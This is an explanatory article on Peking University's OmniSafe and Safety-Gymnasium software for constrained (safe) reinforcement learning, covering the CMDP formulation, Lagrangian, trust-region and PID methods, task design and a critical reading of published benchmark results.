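# OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium: Peking University's software for safe reinforcement learning

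## The research group and the constrained learning problem

OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium are free software packages for safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error while keeping within explicit limits on harm. Both come from PKU-Alignment, a research team at Peking University under Yaodong Yang. Safety-Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks, most of them for robots that must get somewhere without entering hazard zones, hitting obstacles or moving too fast. OmniSafe is a library of about three dozen algorithms for training an agent on such tasks. Both packages formulate the problem mathematically as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which measures success and harm separately and sets an upper limit on harm.

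### The group and its tools

Yang is an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Berggruen Institute's fellowship profile, *Yaodong Yang*. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists Jiaming Ji, Jiayi Zhou and Borong Zhang as the library's core developers and Yang as corresponding author. It appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in September 2024. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents the tasks, appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ji, Zhou and Zhang also share first authorship of the *Safety-Gymnasium* paper.

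PKU-Alignment now describes itself on its public page as a team working on the alignment of large language models. The page gives equal prominence to four pieces of software: OmniSafe, Safety-Gymnasium, Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO) and Safe RLHF, a method for fine-tuning language models under a limit on harmfulness.

The group wrote two libraries of safe learning algorithms, SafePO and OmniSafe. It released SafePO with Safety-Gymnasium and used it to produce the published results on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SafePO has 16 algorithms, each in its own file. OmniSafe is larger and modular, so its algorithms share parts, and it also covers agents that learn from recorded data or from a learned model of their surroundings. The results in the Safety-Gymnasium paper are therefore direct evidence about SafePO's code but only indirect evidence about OmniSafe's.

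Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe each have a predecessor from OpenAI. In 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and separately Safety Starter Agents, the code for the algorithms it had tried on them. Both became outdated. Safety Gym connected to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through a package called mujoco-py, which received no updates or support after 2021 and needed particular compiler versions to install. The starter agents ran on version 1 of the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, which has long been deprecated, and OpenAI had not updated them since their release. Safety-Gymnasium calls MuJoCo directly, and OmniSafe uses PyTorch instead of TensorFlow. OmniSafe may now be falling out of maintenance too. OpenTrain, a machine-compiled index of research software, lists OmniSafe's last code change as 17 March 2025 and had marked it as stale by mid-2026.

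### Reward, cost and a limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the right actions. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent makes errors as it learns, and these can be dangerous. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random near people at the start of training because it does not yet know what to do.

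A CMDP adds a second number to this loop. Besides the reward, each step yields a cost, which counts unsafe events, and the designer sets a limit on how much cost the policy may run up. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, long before neural-network policies, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still treats it as a common framework for the field. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem in essentially this form:

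$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, r the reward at step t, and c the cost of type i at that step. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. 𝔼 is the expectation, an average over all the episodes the policy might produce. Each type of cost has its own limit d. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those that stay within every limit.

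Experimenters usually leave out the discount when they check whether the cost is within the limit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei assign a cost of one to every step on which the robot does something unsafe and add up the costs over an episode of 1,000 steps. They set the limit at 25, so the robot may act unsafely on 2.5 per cent of steps on average. The Peking group kept this limit for SafePO. Under the discounted formula, with a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost at the same rate would total only about 2.5.

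Constrained learning sets a limit on unsafe behavior, while a simpler method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. OpenAI explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

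Ray and colleagues find two faults with the fixed penalty. The designer has to find the right penalty by trial and error, because no formula derives it from a desired level of safety before training. And even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't ensure that the agent stays within the limit during training. Results can be sensitive to the penalty's weight. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs when the penalty weight was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

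Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements tend to saturate: once cost is low enough, reducing it further no longer makes a system usefully safer. A limit on cost reflects this, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding caution after the agent is safe enough. They also expect the same costs to apply across tasks, since a rule against striking people holds whatever a robot is building.

Somebody still has to define the cost, and if the definition leaves out a danger, the constraint does not stop the agent from causing it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the alignment problem (getting a system to do what its user intends) from one function to another. They reply that a program can learn costs from human judgments, just as it can learn rewards, and the Peking group later did this for language models in Safe RLHF. The reply seems fair, but it does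 not help with the simulated tasks, where programmers write the costs by hand.

### Lagrangian methods: adjusting the weight on cost

The first family of algorithms does what OpenAI's example describes and moves the fine up and down. The fine is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a weight on cost that is never negative. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each round of training the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit. In OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of the library's documentation, the developers write the update as

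$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d),\ 0\big)$$

where η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 25, the step size 0.01 and the current weight 0.50. The latest episodes show an average cost of 40, which is 15 over the limit, so the weight rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, to 0.65. One unit of cost now cancels 0.65 units of reward. If the policy becomes more careful and the next average is 15, the weight falls by 0.10, to 0.55. The floor at zero stops the weight from turning into a bonus for harm: from 0.05, the same fall would end at 0. (SafePO passes the excess through Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step, so its actual increments differ from this plain arithmetic.)

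Much of the weight's appeal is that programmers can add it to almost any reinforcement learning algorithm with little change. Adding it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, gives PPO-Lag. But the method is sensitive to its settings. OmniSafe's developers caution that a large initial weight or step size can leave the agent with little reward, while a small one can let it break the limit.

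The cost also tends to swing around the limit before it settles. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute this to the update rule, which adds up past excesses. The weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high weight then pushes the cost well below the limit, the weight falls, and the cost rises again. Badly tuned integral controllers behave the same way, and Stooke and colleagues adopt the remedy control engineers use. They add one term that responds to the size of the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. In their experiments, these terms damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

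### Trust-region and projection methods: restricting each update

The second family tries to keep the policy near the allowed set at every update. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a trust region. Data from the current policy are a poor guide to a very different one, so the algorithm considers only new policies whose action probabilities stay within a set distance δ of the current ones. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Inside that region, CPO picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no policy in the region qualifies, it takes a step that only lowers cost. CPO also uses multipliers, but it computes them afresh at each update instead of carrying them over.

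Achiam and colleagues prove a ceiling on how far one such update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action changes expected cost in the state where the change is greatest. The theorem is useful because it shows that smaller steps reduce the possible overshoot, but its numerical guarantee is weak. With the settings that SafePO uses for CPO, a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the fraction is about 1,400 times ε. An ε of only 0.1 would therefore permit an overshoot of 140, more than the discounted total of 100 that an agent would reach by incurring one unit of cost on every step. The working algorithm also relies on approximations that the theorem does not cover.

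*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each policy update into two steps. (The first author, Tsung-Yen Yang of Princeton, is not a member of the Peking group.) The algorithm first improves reward inside the trust region, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy breaks the cost limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest policy that satisfies an estimate of the constraint. This correction also lets the agent recover when it is already over the limit, though the possible overshoot grows with the size of the existing violation.

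OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* lists PPO-Lag and its relatives under "primal dual" and CPO and the projection methods under "convex optimization", alongside some smaller groups. CPO has stronger theoretical support, and in experiments in 2017 it held cost closer to the limit than a Lagrangian method did. Two years later Ray and colleagues, including CPO's lead author Joshua Achiam, found the opposite on Safety Gym, where CPO broke the limit on nearly every task while the Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it, at a considerable loss of reward. They attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors and to the new tasks being harder. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that most of the earlier CPO experiments had used.

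### What the limit promises

The constraint limits the average cost per episode, so a policy that completes nine episodes without a violation and spends 250 steps of the tenth in a hazard zone has an average cost of exactly 25 and satisfies the limit. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot that scuffs walls, but not where one bad episode could kill someone. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints, including limits on the probability of a high-cost episode, on the average over the worst fraction of episodes, and on each state separately. OmniSafe includes a few algorithms that use other formulations, such as Sauté RL, which aims for safety with probability one, but the standard Safety-Gymnasium comparisons use the average.

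Even that average is only an estimate. SafePO collects 20,000 steps of experience for each update of a single agent, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and a rare disaster can easily be missing from so small a sample.

The constraint by itself also doesn't ensure safety during training. The 2025 survey defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as high reward within the constraints "during training and deployment", but the CMDP only defines which finished policies are acceptable. Under suitable assumptions, a Lagrangian method's guarantee applies to the policy on which training converges, and the policies before it may break the limit many times. CPO aims to nearly satisfy the constraint throughout training, with the weak bound given above. Ray and colleagues add that standard algorithms with neither a model of their surroundings nor a store of past experience must keep running into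 unsafe events to learn about them.

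## Setting up a task and training an agent

A program loads a Safety-Gymnasium task by name, such as SafetyPointGoal1-v0, which OmniSafe's developers use in their examples. The name gives the robot (Point), the task (Goal), the difficulty level (1, on a scale from 0 to 2) and the version (v0). Point is the simplest robot in the package. It moves on a flat plane and takes two commands at each step, one to push it forwards or backwards and one to turn it.

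### One step of SafetyPointGoal1-v0

In Goal, the robot has to reach a marked circle. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* gives the reward for each step as

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})$$

where D is the distance to the goal before and after the step and β is a scaling factor. A robot that closes the distance from 1.50 to 1.48 earns 0.02β, and it loses the same amount if it backs away again. Reaching the circle earns a bonus. The goal then jumps to a new random place while the rest of the layout stays put, and the episode runs on until it has lasted 1,000 steps.

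Level 0 has no hazards or vases. Level 1 adds eight hazards and one vase. Entering a hazard incurs cost, but hitting the vase does not. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases over a larger area, and both incur cost.

The policy receives 60 numbers at each step. Twelve come from motion sensors such as an accelerometer and a gyroscope. The other 48 come from simulated lidar (range-finding by laser), with 16 readings each for the goal, the hazards and the vases. Each lidar detects only one class of object, so the agent doesn't have to tell vases from hazards, as a real robot would.

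After each action, the simulator returns six values: the new observation, the reward, the cost, two flags that show whether the episode has ended and why, and a dictionary of extra information. Gymnasium, the standard interface for reinforcement learning tasks, returns all of these except the cost. For software that expects the standard interface, a small conversion program moves the cost into the dictionary. The sample program in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* totals reward and cost separately. The cost limit is a setting of the training algorithm, not the task, so two researchers can train on the same task under different limits.

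### Robots, tasks and sources of cost

A user can change the robot without changing the task. SafetyAntGoal1-v0 has the same goal, hazards and vase, but the Ant has four legs, and the agent must coordinate eight joints to move at all. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Racecar steers with its front wheels like a real car. Doggo is another four-legged robot. Ji and colleagues took Point, Car and Doggo from Safety Gym and added Racecar and Ant for Safety-Gymnasium.

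Besides Goal, the navigation tasks include Button, where the robot must touch whichever button is lit, and Push, where it moves a box to a series of positions. In Run, it starts in a random direction and crosses to the far side of the map. Circle has the most compact definition:

$$R = \frac{v \cdot (-y,\, x)}{1 + \big|\sqrt{x^2 + y^2} - r_0\big|}, \qquad C = \mathbb{1}\big[\,|x| > x_{\lim}\big]$$

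Here (x, y) is the robot's position, v its velocity and r₀ the radius of the circle. The top of the fraction is large when the robot moves fast around the centre, and the bottom grows as the robot moves away from the circle. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Part of the circle lies beyond the boundary at x_lim, so the agent can't follow all of it without incurring cost, and the best safe route replaces that part with straight lines.

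Most costs come from objects. Hazards are areas that the robot should not enter, and pillars are large fixed cylinders that it should not touch. Vases are fragile, and the robot incurs a cost if it touches or moves one. Gremlins are moving objects in the Button tasks. In Circle, the robot incurs a cost when it crosses a wall as it leaves the safe area.

By default, Safety Gym reduced each type of cost to 0 or 1 at every step. Ji and colleagues object that this loses information, since sending a vase flying should incur a higher cost than nudging it. The objection is reasonable, but with graded costs, a limit of 25 no longer means 25 unsafe steps.

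The published definitions of cost conflict for the Velocity tasks, in which walking and swimming robots earn reward by moving fast. In their main text, Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the norm of the velocity, which is the speed. In their appendix, they set it at 1 for each step on which the speed exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* gives the same rule as the appendix, and only this rule makes sense with a cost limit of 25. The Ant's threshold is 2.62, so if the cost were the speed itself, an Ant moving at exactly this permitted speed would accumulate a cost of about 2,600 in 1,000 steps.

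The developers set each threshold at half the top speed that PPO reached after a million steps of training. The threshold therefore depends on how fast an unconstrained agent runs, not on the speed at which a robot would break or hurt someone. Between v0 and v1 of these tasks, the humanoid's threshold fell from 2.35 to 1.41 and the one-legged hopper's doubled from 0.37 to 0.74, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

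Users can also build their own tasks, which Ji and colleagues estimate takes no more than 100 lines of code on average. The user places objects and writes the reward function, and the software calculates the cost from the objects. Adding "Debug" to a task's name lets the user drive the simpler robots from the keyboard and quickly check that costs appear where they should.

### Cameras, several agents and robot hands

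The camera-only tasks replace the labelled lidar with color images, with or without depth. Some take place on a construction site, where the robot must dock at set positions or push a box while keeping out of restricted areas and, at the highest level, away from fuel drums or exhaust fans. Others take place on a racetrack. Without separate lidars to help, the agent has to learn from pixels what is dangerous.

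In the multi-agent tasks, all agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. Some of these tasks divide control of a single body among the agents. In the Ant, for example, one agent may control the front legs and another the back legs, or four agents may each control one leg. In the multi-agent version of Goal, each agent seeks a target of its own color and must avoid hazards and the other agents.

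The robot-hand tasks run on Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses graphics processors to run many copies at once. A ball drops near the right hand, which must catch it and throw it to the left. Joint 4 of the forefinger, which moves the finger sideways, can turn 20 degrees either way, and the constraint allows only half of that:

$$c_t = \mathbb{1}\big(\theta_4 \notin [-10^\circ,\, 10^\circ]\big)$$

θ₄ is the angle of the joint. A stricter version also confines two other joints of the finger to between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, out of a range of 0 to 90. The cost is 1 if any of the three joints is out of bounds, and still 1 if all of them are. Such a constraint leaves no room for argument about whether a violation occurred, which is much harder to achieve for a rule such as "do not startle people". Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not fully cover safety rules of that human-centered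 kind.

### How OmniSafe trains an agent

The training script in the OmniSafe paper by Ji and colleagues is a few lines long. The user imports the library, names the task SafetyPointGoal1-v0 and creates an agent with the algorithm PPOLag, OmniSafe's name for PPO-Lag. Three commands then train the agent, display an episode on screen and evaluate the agent over one episode, which is only enough to check that the code works.

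To switch to CPO, the user changes only the algorithm's name. In the CPO example in OmniSafe's *Introduction*, the agent trains on the same task for 10 million steps. It collects 20,000 steps of experience in each round and then learns from them, so training takes 500 rounds, or 10,000 episodes.

Within each round, data travel in a loop:

1. One or more copies of the task run side by side and produce observations, rewards and costs. Programmers call these copies vectorised environments.
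2. Environment wrappers, small programs around the task, restart finished episodes and can put the inputs on a common scale.
3. An adapter prepares the data for the type of algorithm in use. For PPO-Lag it stores recent experience, while for other types it may train a model of the surroundings or assemble a fixed dataset.
4. The learner trains the neural networks. One network is the policy, and two others, known as critics, predict future reward and future cost.
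5. An action wrapper converts the policy's output into commands that the robot accepts, for instance by rescaling them, and the loop begins again.

A user with enough processors can run this whole loop in several processes at once. Each process gathers its own experience, and the processes periodically pool their gradients (the corrections to the networks) and synchronise their weights, so they all train the same policy.

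The design pays off when a researcher wants to change the problem and keep the algorithm. Ji and colleagues give the example of Sauté RL, a method that Aivar Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022. Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. Leaving out discounting, the budget z starts at 1 and shrinks with each cost:

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}$$

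With a limit d of 25, ten unsafe steps bring the budget down to 0.6. Once the budget runs out, the agent receives a fixed penalty in place of its normal reward. The policy can therefore learn to take a shortcut through a hazard early in an episode and to go around when little budget is left. A policy in the ordinary CMDP can't do this, because its observations don't show how much cost it has accumulated.

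The Sauté adapter changes only the data that reaches the learner. It tracks the budget, adds it to the observation and alters the reward, and PPO then trains as usual without a multiplier. The budget applies to each episode, so one episode with a very high cost incurs the penalty even if the average over many episodes is within the limit. However, the penalty is only an incentive, and a badly trained agent can still exceed the budget.

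### Choosing an algorithm and a library

OmniSafe's four main categories of algorithms differ in where the agent's experience comes from. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the list of algorithms.

| Category | Source of experience | Algorithms in OmniSafe | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Fresh runs of the current policy | 13, including PPO-Lag and CPO | Fast, cheap simulators |
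| Off-policy | A store of past runs, used repeatedly | 6, all Lagrangian or PID versions of the standard algorithms DDPG, TD3 and SAC | Slow or expensive simulators |
| Model-based | A learned model in which the agent tries out plans | 4, including SafeLOOP | Systems where each real step is costly but the dynamics are learnable |
| Offline | A fixed set of recorded data | 3, including BCQ-Lag | Systems where trial and error is too dangerous |

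Another six algorithms reformulate the problem, as Sauté RL does. Two of these end an episode early when the agent breaks the limit.

For SafetyPointGoal1-v0, an on-policy algorithm is a natural first choice, since simulated steps run quickly and most of the library's algorithms are on-policy. An offline agent does nothing dangerous while it learns, but it can learn only from recorded data. If no one went near a hazard while the data were recorded, the agent has no examples of what happens there. Model-based methods have a similar weakness, since a plan that is safe in the learned model may not be safe in the actual environment.

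SafePO is the better choice for reading or altering all of a single algorithm, or for reproducing the results in the Safety-Gymnasium paper. It is also the one to use for multi-agent tasks, since four of its 16 algorithms are for several agents and OmniSafe lists none. Six of the 16, including PPO, ignore cost and serve for comparison, which leaves ten safe algorithms. Of the two, only OmniSafe supports off-policy, model-based or offline learning, and its shared modules make new combinations easier.

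### Use and upkeep

OmniSafe has a modest following. Its developers list six papers from 2023 and 2024 that used it, some their own and some by outside researchers, most of them at leading machine-learning conferences. Pepy, which tracks downloads of Python packages, has counted 28,670 in total and 1,239 in a recent 30-day period. These figures include automated downloads by testing systems, so they overstate the number of people using it. On PKU-Alignment's public page, OmniSafe has about 1,100 stars, compared with 571 for Safety-Gymnasium and 415 for SafePO.

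New releases of both packages stopped some time ago. Safety CLI, a database of software vulnerabilities, dates OmniSafe's latest full release, 0.5.0, to 4 May 2024 and also lists a beta of 0.5.1. The group published 13 versions of Safety-Gymnasium in 2023, the last on 24 August.

Changes to the code continued for longer. SourcePulse's *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment*, a tracker page from May 2026, dates OmniSafe's last change to about a year earlier, which fits OpenTrain's date of March 2025. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed SafePO's last change as 20 March 2024. Safety-Gymnasium was changed on 27 February 2025 and updated again that December.

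The practical risk with both packages is their reliance on old versions of other software. OmniSafe's developers test it only on Python 3.8 to 3.10, and Safety-Gymnasium does not support Python 3.11 because of a conflict with pygame, a graphics package. Python's maintainers scheduled security updates for 3.10, the newest of the tested versions, to end in October 2026. Safety-Gymnasium also requires exactly version 2.3.0 of MuJoCo. Both packages still work with the right old versions, but setting up such an environment gets harder each year, as it did for Safety Gym.

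## Judging whether a trained agent is safe and useful

The main evidence on how well these algorithms work comes from experiments that Ji and colleagues published with Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. They ran SafePO's 16 algorithms on 54 tasks with a cost limit of 25. Forty are navigation tasks, made up of Goal, Button, Push and Circle, each with five robots and two levels of difficulty. The other 14 are velocity tasks, six for a single agent and eight for several agents. The experiments did not include the camera tasks or the robot hands.

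### Reading the results table

The main table gives each algorithm two normalised scores per task. The reward score is the algorithm's reward divided by PPO's reward on the same task, and the cost score is its cost divided by the cost limit. On PointGoal1, for example, PPO earned a reward of 26.32, and the cost limit was 25. PPO-Lag earned 12.46 at a cost of 37.62, so its reward score is 12.46 / 26.32 = 0.47 and its cost score is 37.62 / 25 = 1.50. A cost score above 1 means the agent violated the limit, and it makes sense to check this before the reward.

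The four rows of the table below show reward followed by cost for four of the algorithms. TRPO-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to trust region policy optimization, an older algorithm related to PPO.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| DoggoButton1 | 1.00 / 7.57 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 1.27 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
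| PointPush1 | 1.00 / 2.31 | 0.98 / 1.33 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 2.22 / 0.80 |
| HumanoidVel | 1.00 / 38.42 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.71 / 0.01 |

On PointGoal1, only TRPO-Lag is within the limit, and it earns 72 per cent of PPO's reward. CPO earns slightly more than TRPO-Lag but exceeds the limit by a tenth.

An agent with a low cost is safe, but it is of little use unless it also does its task. On DoggoButton1, PPO-Lag has a cost of only 0.03 but earns one per cent of PPO's reward, so a robot that stood still would do about as well.

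The PointPush1 results can mislead for a different reason. PPO learned the task badly, so its reward is too low a baseline. CPO earns more than twice as much reward while staying within the cost limit, but this doesn't show that safety improved performance, because a limit on cost can never raise the best achievable reward.

### Velocity tasks and navigation tasks

The velocity tasks produced the best results. Without a constraint, the Ant robot trained with PPO broke the speed limit on about 944 of every 1,000 steps. Averaged over the six single-agent tasks, PPO-Lag cut cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent. Much of the lost reward is due to the task design, which rewards speed but sets the limit at half the speed an unconstrained agent reached.

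Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average episode cost within the limit on velocity tasks. However, four of the table's 48 entries for these algorithms are above 1: TRPO-Lag on HalfCheetah (1.01) and Humanoid (2.38), PPO-Lag on Swimmer (1.11), and FOCOPS, which solves a trust-region problem and projects the answer back onto the policy network, on Swimmer (1.30).

The statement matches the table when results are averaged across the six tasks, though only barely for TRPO-Lag, whose mean is 0.98. The average is not much use to someone with one humanoid robot, because good results on the Ant task don't offset the humanoid's violations. The Humanoid result also doesn't seem to be specific to SafePO's code, since OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* documentation page gives a cost of 59.56 for the same algorithm and task, against SafePO's 59.85. The standard deviation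 is 117.37, about twice the mean, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the excess.

The multi-agent results follow the same pattern. MACPO, the multi-agent version of CPO, exceeded the cost limit on four of the eight tasks, although its average cost was within the limit. MAPPO-Lag, the multi-agent version of PPO-Lag, exceeded the limit on one task, with a cost of 59.73. In that task, two agents share the body of a swimmer. The task appears in the paper's appendix but not in its main multi-agent table.

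Navigation is harder. On the 20 level 1 tasks in the main table, PPO-Lag ended over the limit in 6, and CPO and TRPO-Lag in 12 each. PPO-Lag's better record is partly due to excessive caution. In 7 of the 14 tasks where it kept to the limit, it earned less than 15 per cent of PPO's reward. It exceeded the limit in 9 of the 20 level 2 tasks, which are in the appendix. In the level 2 Goal task, its Ant had a cost of zero but a reward of only 1.01, compared with 86.14 for PPO.

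Ji and colleagues link the difference to randomness. Navigation tasks vary more from episode to episode, and on these tasks the algorithms' performance oscillates strongly and their scores differ more.

### Why the cost oscillates, and what a PID controller does

During training, PPO-Lag spent more time than CPO both far above the limit and far below it. The cause is the multiplier's running sum of past excesses, and Stooke and colleagues show that the policy and the multiplier together behave like a weight on a spring. For a constraint that must hold exactly, the motion follows

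$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\,g\,\nabla g = 0$$

Here x represents the policy's parameters, and the dots mark their speed and acceleration over training. The excess cost is g, and ∇g is the direction in which it rises fastest. The last term is the spring, which pulls the cost back to the limit with a strength that depends on the multiplier's learning rate α. The matrix A acts as friction, and if it is weak, the cost oscillates around the limit. The plain method has β = 0. Making the multiplier respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated excess gives a positive β, which adds friction in the direction that changes the cost.

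A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering, combines these two responses with a third:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\max(J_k - J_{k-1},\,0),\ 0\big)$$

$$e_k = J_k - d, \qquad I_k = \max(I_{k-1} + e_k,\ 0)$$

J is the measured cost, d the limit, e the current excess and I the running sum of excesses. The three gains K set the strength of each response. SafePO uses 0.1 for the proportional gain and 0.01 for the other two. Suppose the sum stands at 60 and the cost is falling, with readings of 40, 25 and 15 over the next three rounds:

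| Cost | Excess | Sum of excesses | Weight from the sum alone | Full PID weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 25 | 0 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 15 | −10 | 65 | 0.65 | 0 |

The PID weight is high while the cost is well over the limit and drops as soon as the cost is under control. A weight based on the sum alone barely changes, so it keeps penalizing an agent that is already safe. The derivative term is zero here because it acts only when the cost is rising. When that happens, it can raise the weight before the cost reaches the limit.

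Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on four Safety Gym tasks, averaging four runs for each setting. The term reduced total violations over a wide range of integral gains. A very high integral gain also removed the swings without the proportional term, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

SafePO's version, CPPO-PID, also spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lag did, and earned similar reward. But its finished policies exceeded the limit in 11 of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks, nearly twice as many as PPO-Lag's, and in several of those tasks their cost was more than double the limit. Damping the swings evidently does not ensure that training ends with a safe policy.

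Ji and Yang of the Peking group later co-wrote *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses OmniSafe to test another controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC continually estimates changes in cost that the multiplier did not cause, and corrects for them. It also starts with a lenient cost target and smoothly tightens it to the real limit. On a Goal task with the Racecar, PPO exceeded the limit for 81 per cent of training with the plain multiplier, 72 per cent with PID and 47 per cent with ADRC. The spread between runs was about 19 to 25 percentage points, so PID's small advantage over the plain multiplier could be due to chance. Even with ADRC, the average cost during training was 30.

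PID control also needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues say that gains that work on one task rarely suit another. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, with several constraints at once, cost stayed reasonably stable near the limits only within a narrow range of gains.

### Checking the code against earlier code

An algorithm can also fail because of a programming error. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO's versions of four algorithms with earlier code on ten tasks, and concluded that SafePO matches or outperforms the alternatives. They scored each version by dividing its average reward by its average cost. PPO-Lag scores 0.64 in SafePO and 0.41 in OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents. CPO scores 0.56 in SafePO, 0.27 in OpenAI's code and 0.17 in a third library, RL-Safety-Algorithms.

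The ratio of reward to cost is a poor measure when cost only has to stay within a limit. An agent with a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.1 scores 1.0, while one with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.9 scores 0.89, even though both are within the limit and the second earns eight times the reward.

SafePO's Lagrangian methods look weaker in the individual results. OpenAI's PPO-Lag stayed within the cost limit on all four navigation tasks in the comparison, while SafePO's did so on only two. On PointGoal1, OpenAI's older code had both a higher reward (0.66 against 0.47) and a lower cost (0.77 against 1.50). TRPO-Lag stayed within the limit on three of the four tasks in OpenAI's code, all four in RL-Safety-Algorithms and one in SafePO. SafePO's main advantages are its higher rewards on the velocity tasks and its version of CPO, which exceeds the limit on navigation tasks by much less than OpenAI's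 does.

In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues say they tested the library's algorithms on Safety Gym and velocity tasks to confirm that the results agree with the original papers. The detailed figures are in the documentation, which compares OmniSafe's algorithms without constraints with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. OmniSafe's PPO earned the highest reward on four of six velocity tasks. On the Ant it earned 4,296, against 2,607 for Tianshou and 1,781 for Stable-Baselines3. On the HalfCheetah it came last, with 3,507 against 6,299 and 5,075. These figures make a major programming error in PPO unlikely, but they don't test the code that handles constraints.

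OmniSafe's results can be compared with those of SafePO, although the same group wrote both. PPO-Lag's reward on Ant is 3,262 in OmniSafe and 3,222 in SafePO. On PointGoal1 the rewards are also close, at 12.96 and 12.46, but the costs are 25.80 and 37.62. OmniSafe's cost has a standard deviation of 34.99. If it is the mean of ten independent evaluations, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 51, and with fifty it would still run from about 16 to 36. PPO-Lag's violation of the cost limit on PointGoal1 looks clear in the results table, but it may be partly luck.

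### CRAX: faster simulation and more repetitions

Repeating runs is the obvious remedy, but Safety-Gymnasium is slow because it simulates most tasks on ordinary processors. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Eindhoven University of Technology that runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor. Its eight kinds of task include navigation and velocity tasks based on those in Safety-Gymnasium, as well as new ones, such as walking with some legs held off the ground.

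Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task. On the same machine, CRAX reached about 340,000 on a humanoid task and about a million on two others, which is 25 to 180 times as fast. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies of a task were running. The full set of CRAX experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year.

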